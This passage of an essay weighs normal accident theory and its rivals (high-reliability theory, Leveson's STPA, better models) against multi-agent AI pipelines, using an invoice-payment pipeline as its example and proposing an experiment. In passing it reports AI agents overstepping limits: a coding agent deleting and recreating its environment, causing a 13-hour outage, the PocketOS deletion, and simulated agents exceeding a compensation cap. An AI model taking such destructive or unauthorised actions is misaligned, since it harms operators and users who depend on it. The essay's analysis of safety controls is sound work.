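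The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how an organisation can come to regard this as safe. Before the *Challenger* shuttle broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Each flight that returned safely made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because people sincerely believe that the practice is safe.

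In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers are repeating the pattern. They name four causes: pressure to release products, confidence drawn from earlier success, information that does not reach decision-makers, and overseers who lose their independence. For example, competition makes a safety test that might delay a release look like an obstacle, and each release without a disaster lowers the standard of evidence for the next. They reason by analogy from *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and acknowledge that three disasters can't show how often such drift ends in disaster. Their argument also concerns the companies that build models, not those that run pipelines.

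The part about earlier success applies to pipelines with little change. Suppose that dropping a check raises the rate of wrong payments from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000. The chance of getting through the next 1,000 invoices without a wrong payment would fall from 98% to 82%, so the company would probably see no wrong payments whether or not it kept the check.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal's simulation shows how a useful check can look useless. When all the faults were visible, such as timeouts, removing the verifier cut calls by 30% and left the success rate at 99.3%. When tools returned wrong but plausible results, systems without a verifier passed on a wrong answer in 13% to 18% of cases, and the system with one never did. The simulated verifier was unrealistically good, but a company that tested only for timeouts would have had a sound reason to remove its verifier.

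### Speed, outages and restored reviews

Companies have restored some slack after outages. In March 2026, Amazon's retail business began to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the *Financial Times* on an internal note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Separately, an AWS cost calculator was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after a coding agent decided to delete and recreate its working environment. Orosz blames the engineers who gave the agent such broad permissions, so this was a failure of separation more than of review.

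The account doesn't establish how many of Amazon's outages AI caused, or whether the new rule reduced them. The rule depends on senior engineers having time to read the changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists reviewers' attention as a limited resource that can run out independently of computing power.

In an earlier incident involving ordinary software, engineers at Slack, the workplace-messaging company, added servers to an overloaded internal service, and the extra traffic made another service fail. They then added circuit breakers to the system that builds and tests their code, so that it postponed or dropped requests when other services were performing poorly. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, introduced after the PocketOS incident, is the clearest case of a company restoring slack because of an agent.

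Figures on faster delivery are easier to find than figures on its effect on reliability. Orosz reports that Uber engineers who use AI heavily submit 52% more code changes than those who use it less, and notes that the company's account did not mention quality. The heavy users may also have been more productive to begin with. If the share of faulty changes stayed the same, 52% more changes would mean 52% more faulty ones. Testing whether AI has made reliability worse would require comparing the number of incidents per change, and how long each incident lasted, before and after engineers adopted it. Orosz also reports that Meta has started to consider engineers' use of AI in performance reviews, which is the kind of pressure Rasmussen described.

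### The case against slack

Slack costs money every day, and most of it goes unused. Suppose a ten-minute call to a supplier costs the company $5 in wages, the average payment is $2,000, and 1 in 10,000 payments would otherwise go to the wrong account. Calling about every payment would cost $50,000 for each $2,000 saved, so the company would do better to accept the loss.

Waiting can also do harm. A supplier that gets its money late may stop deliveries, and an agent that pauses for approval while repairing a telephone network leaves customers without service. Even a queue, the simplest form of slack, can cause harm. In Zhang and Wang's experiment, requests waited in the long queue until they were too old to be worth answering. Limiting the queue to 100 requests restored service, although the server then rejected more requests from the burst.

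*ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of an agent system in which added coordination did not help, found that retries waste time and money when the cause of a failure is permanent, such as a missing file. Timeouts were more common in the version with more recovery features. The paper warns that timeouts can push an agent to answer hastily, with less checking.

Slack also doesn't protect anyone if nobody can use it. For example, a backup model may fail during an outage if the company has never switched to it before. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tests this kind of switch by making a provider fail mid-conversation, just as the user asks a question that depends on earlier messages. The backup model has to answer from whatever part of the conversation reaches it.

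These are strong arguments against adding slack everywhere, but they are weaker when it is added only where it is most useful. If 1 in 100 changed account numbers were wrong, phoning only the suppliers whose numbers have changed would cost $500 for each wrong payment of $2,000 prevented. Brooker also expects the number and seriousness of agents' mistakes to limit the use of agents more than any lack of ability does. If so, a company that pays for a few well-placed checks may be able to give its agents more work.

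## Is normal accident theory the right theory for agent pipelines?

The case for slack rests partly on Perrow's claim that complexity and tight coupling together make accidents inevitable. Sociologists and engineers have disputed that claim since 1984, and a few have tested it. Some critics propose other theories, and a designer who followed them would spend money on something other than slack.

### Objections from the theory's own industries

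Perrow judged each industry's complexity and coupling without measuring them. In a footnote to his book, quoted in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), he conceded that he might have inferred both properties partly from how often system accidents happened. If he judged air traffic control loosely coupled because it had few accidents, its good record is not evidence for the theory. Perrow saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" in his own survey and wanted the theory tested on new systems, using more rigorous concepts.

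Judgements about how tightly a system is coupled can also be wrong. Before 2000, many people feared that date faults in computers would trigger one another around the world. Some cash machines, power plants and traffic lights did fail, but they failed separately. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

People also disagree about which accidents count as normal accidents. Perrow classed Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* as avoidable component failures, yet a *Technology Review* article of March 2000 on the new edition of his book said these disasters had borne out his warnings perfectly. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, point out that the classification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. For example, the invoice pipeline might pay twice because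 the bank was slow to confirm and the orchestrator retried the payment. That is an unexpected interaction between two parts if the system includes the bank, but a badly handled outside delay if it doesn't. Silvast and Kelman add that no accident-free record can refute a theory that predicts an accident eventually. They still want designers to use the theory, because people keep building risky systems as if it were false.

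In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its concepts badly and gives policymakers little help. Hopkins's *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001) attributes even Perrow's main example to management failures, especially failures to pass on information. The memo that spent nineteen months between departments supports this. Sending it promptly might well have prevented that accident, but it would not have helped with a combination of failures that nobody had yet seen, which is the kind Perrow thought inevitable.

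Leveson and colleagues also compare Perrow's grid with accident records. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous corner, but no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airlines are very safe. Mining, which he placed lower, has a terrible record. These records are weaker evidence against Perrow than they seem, because he attributed most mining accidents to component failures and expected system accidents to be rare. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as dangerous manufacturing that the grid misclassifies, but Perrow had put them in the dangerous corner. Their stronger argument is that designs differ within an industry, so one should classify a particular plant rather than "nuclear power" as a whole.

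### Tests on refineries and nuclear weapons

Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) tested the theory statistically by comparing individual plants. Wolf treated a refinery as a network of processing units, pipes and control points, and used the number of each to estimate how many states the plant could be in, a method described in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005). Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material.

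*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that accidental releases were also related to the resources a refinery had (p = 0.01). Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budgets as well as from the process itself, which fits the way companies remove slack from pipelines.

These results are the best statistical support the theory has, but other explanations fit them too. An index that counts units and pipes rises with the size of the plant, and a bigger plant has more places to leak. A refinery that is short of money may skip maintenance and suffer ordinary component failures. Wolf counted releases and fires of every kind, whereas Perrow's theory concerns only those caused by unforeseen interactions.

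In a study published in 1993, Sagan tested whether normal accident theory or its main rival, high-reliability theory, better explained accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. According to *Accidents, Normal*, high-reliability theory explained them less well. Sagan also found that the organisations' own interests often kept them from learning from accidents. But Leveson and colleagues note that one could read the same near misses as proof of luck or of good defences. Sagan compared explanations after the event, which is a weaker test than predicting which systems will fail.

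Sammarco tested an earlier step in Perrow's argument, that complexity stops operators from understanding a system. Thirty-two people used a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system, with half starting on each. They found the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. The experiment shows that researchers can vary complexity and measure its effect on people, though it involved no accidents.

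### Well-run organisations

High-reliability researchers began by studying organisations that did dangerous work and had few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the low number of accidents to training, backup staff and equipment, and a willingness to let the person with the most expertise decide. If they are right, an organisation can avoid both the problem Perrow saw in redundancy and his dilemma about central control.

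In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) applied research on high-reliability organisations to AI. Members of these organisations study near misses as closely as accidents, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They seek several interpretations of an odd event, keep a few people fully aware of current operations, and practise improvising. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt the work.

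Dietterich wants AI systems and the people around them to work this way as one team, and opposes using AI where the surrounding organisation can't. His example is the police in South Wales, whose face-recognition cameras at 15 events found 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers at an event can check each alarm, but an officer wearing a camera with the same software can't do so during an armed confrontation.

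On this view, two companies running identical pipelines could have very different accident records, depending on how their staff behave. For the invoice pipeline, this would mean investigating each wrong payment caught before the money is sent as if it had gone through, and letting any employee stop payments. People, rather than automatic checks, found most of the personal assistant's silent failures, which gives this view some support.

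However, the organisations studied may have been safe for other reasons. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that these organisations were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. Their staff also knew the technology almost completely, and it changed slowly, advantages that a company replacing its language model twice a year does not have.

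Even letting anyone halt the work is safe only in some systems. The lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing because the sky around the ship is nearly empty. Leveson and colleagues report that at busy airports, pilots who called off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. In agent pipelines, an employee can safely stop an invoice payment, but stopping agents halfway through repairs to a telephone network might make the outage worse. High-reliability practices are therefore easiest to apply to the pipelines that Perrow would consider least worrying.

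### Accidents as failures of control

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents come from inadequate control and can happen without any part failing. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft extended its legs during descent, the movement produced brief signals, as engineers knew it would. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines. The lander crashed although its legs, software and engines had all worked as specified.

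The invoice pipeline could have an accident of this kind. Suppose a supplier writes in June that it will have a new bank account from 1 July. The third agent records the new account number immediately, and the fourth agent sends June's payment to that account, which doesn't exist yet. Both agents did their jobs, so testing either one alone would reveal nothing wrong.

Leveson proposes deciding which states the system must never enter and then making sure something prevents them. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), begins with the losses people want to avoid, such as money sent to a stranger. The analyst works back to the hazardous states that could lead to a loss, and then to the actions that could cause those states. A payment, for example, can be unsafe because it goes out at all, goes out too early or never goes out. The analyst then turns each unsafe action into a constraint,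 such as "never pay a new account before its start date".

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this thinking to AI. They argue that benchmark scores, alignment training and guard models deal with components, so they cannot by themselves show that a whole system is safe. They also argue that people in the organisation usually knew of the danger before a disaster and failed to act, and so reject the idea that disasters are freak results of unforeseeable interactions. Their evidence comes from past disasters, not experiments with AI.

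*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to something close to an agent pipeline: a language model with programs that validate its output, a vote, an export gate, and an engineer on call. The hazards it identifies include a model call that nobody logs, instructions that change between runs, and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. These all lie between the components, like many of the personal assistant's failures. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes enforcing the resulting constraints by tracking where data came from. In the invoice pipeline, the software could mark an account number read from a scan as unconfirmed, and the payment tool would reject it.

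Leveson's theory predicts that severe failures will cluster where nobody enforces a constraint, however many links the pipeline has. The simulated customer-service agents fit this prediction well, because they stopped exceeding the company's compensation cap once the researchers changed the controls, even though they still shared one budget.

Perrow would reply that designers can't write a constraint for an interaction they haven't imagined. Dulac and colleagues answer that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. For instance, a rule that the assistant's owner must get a reply or an alarm within an hour would have exposed the HEARTBEAT.md failure even if nobody had foreseen what a note in that file could do. This answer is convincing for losses that people can name in advance and detect independently, but weaker when the monitor can fail along with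 the thing it monitors, as in the assistant's backup failure.

### Developers who never meet the users

In *Machine Failing*, a study of American military software, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) traces some accidents to decisions made years before anyone used the system. Contractors usually worked from a fixed specification, and the people who would operate the system tried it only near the end of development, when changes were expensive.

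In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew thought the plane was descending towards them, but it was climbing. Their display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so they had to compare readings in their heads or on paper. One of the contractor's engineers, who had combat experience, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. In 2017, ten sailors died when the USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker after confusion over its touch-screen steering. The Navy then asked crews what they wanted, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

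Ding objects to calling these normal accidents. Both systems were complex, but he argues that anyone who asked the operators could have predicted much of the trouble. He accepts that Perrow's theory explains part of the record. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down an American fighter after radars working close together produced false missile tracks, an interaction that would have been hard to discover beforehand. But the Patriot's difficulty in telling friend from foe had already appeared in training exercises.

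For contrast, Ding describes the software that planned flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with its users, and when the number of flights overloaded it, they had fixes in place within 12 hours. This is only one success, over 17 days, compared with three failures chosen for study, and several causes overlapped in each. Ding also suggests that poor contact with users can make a system complex and tightly coupled. If so, his explanation and Perrow's could both be right.

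If the same holds for agents, investigators of severe pipeline failures should often find that users had complained about the problem or worked around it. The PocketOS deletion partly fits, since Railway acknowledged that its design hadn't made clear how much an access token could do. A company following Ding's advice would let the accounts department try an early version of the invoice pipeline on old invoices, while the developers could still change the order of its steps. Someone in the department would probably know that suppliers announce new accounts in advance.

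### Better models

A more optimistic view is that agent pipelines fail mainly because today's models make mistakes, so better models will remove most of the problem. Most of the 95 failed runs began with an agent's bad decision or fabrication, and a better model should produce fewer of both.

The argument is even stronger for accidents that need several faults at once. Suppose a severe accident requires four independent faults, each present in 1% of runs. All four then occur together in one run in 100 million. Halving the rate of each fault halves the failures that need only one of them, but cuts the four-fault accidents to a sixteenth. Better components would then reduce the multiple-fault accidents Perrow describes faster than single-fault ones. Better models could also simplify pipelines, because a company may be able to replace a team of agents with one agent that does well enough alone.

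This view predicts that a company will have fewer severe failures after it installs a better model, even if it changes nothing else. If this view is right, companies should spend on models first and avoid elaborate safeguards that the next model may make unnecessary.

The arithmetic assumes that the faults are independent and that the models cause all of them. If two of the four faults are in ordinary software, making the other two half as likely only cuts accidents to a quarter, and the benefit is smaller still if the models share mistakes. A more capable model also can't make up for missing information. Even the strongest models in Li's experiments often repeated an action when the first request was only delayed, because they couldn't tell a delayed request from a lost one. The lander's software would have shut down the engines however reliably it followed its specification. Better models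 are therefore a good way to reduce the most common recorded faults, but they would do little to prevent the accidents that most interested Perrow and Leveson.

### An experiment that could refute Perrow

No experiment can refute the claim that an accident will happen eventually. If 10,000 runs produce no severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. But Perrow's theory also implies that complexity and tight coupling are especially dangerous in combination, which an experiment could contradict.

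Researchers could build four versions of the invoice pipeline in a simulated company, all with the same model and the same number of agents and steps. They would test every agent alone to confirm that it was equally reliable in all four, then inject the same faults at the same rates. In the linear versions, each agent would have its own records and budget. In the complex ones, agents would share both, and later results would feed back to earlier agents. The company could cancel payments for two days in the loosely coupled versions, but not at all in the tightly coupled ones. All four would have a supervisor who could see the scans and phone suppliers, because time to cancel a payment helps only if someone can check the invoice.

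Leveson and colleagues raise a problem for any such design. Engineers usually define coupling as how much the parts depend on one another, and more dependence creates more complex interactions, so researchers couldn't vary coupling without also varying complexity. This design mostly avoids the problem by limiting "coupling" to time and reversibility. The researchers could check this by asking people to predict what each version would do, much as Sammarco did. If the tightly coupled versions are no harder to predict than the loosely coupled ones, only the coupling has changed.

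They would also have to define a severe failure beforehand, for example as a loss of more than $10,000 that the company can't recover within 30 days. Nobody could then relabel the results or redraw the system's boundary to save the theory. The table gives invented counts of severe failures per 1,000 runs.

| Version | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear | 2 | 5 |
| Complex, if the two effects simply add up | 4 | 7 |
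| Complex, if the combination is especially dangerous | 4 | 30 |

The 4 and the 5 don't seem to count against the theory. They would if it predicted that severe failures rise only when both properties are high, but that reading seems too strict, because Perrow knew that a dam, which is linear and tightly coupled, can fail disastrously. The result for the complex, tightly coupled version matters most. Tight coupling multiplies failures by 2.5 in the linear pipeline, and the same increase in the complex one would give 10. A result near 7 or 10 would mean that the combination adds no special danger, and would be strong evidence against applying Perrow's theory to pipelines like this one. A result near 30 would support applying it, and 1,000 runs of each version would be enough to tell these outcomes apart.

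The researchers could then change one thing at a time in the complex, tightly coupled version. If Leveson is right, a rule that blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts should remove most of the extra failures without making the pipeline simpler. Adding a supervisor trained in high-reliability habits would test a second theory, and redesigning the pipeline with the accounts department would test a third. To test the argument from better models, the researchers would have to stop injecting faults at a fixed rate and let a stronger model make its own errors.

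The people who build the complex version will know its hidden connections, and a supervisor who also knew them would face no surprises. A separate team should therefore supervise, with only the documents a real company would have.
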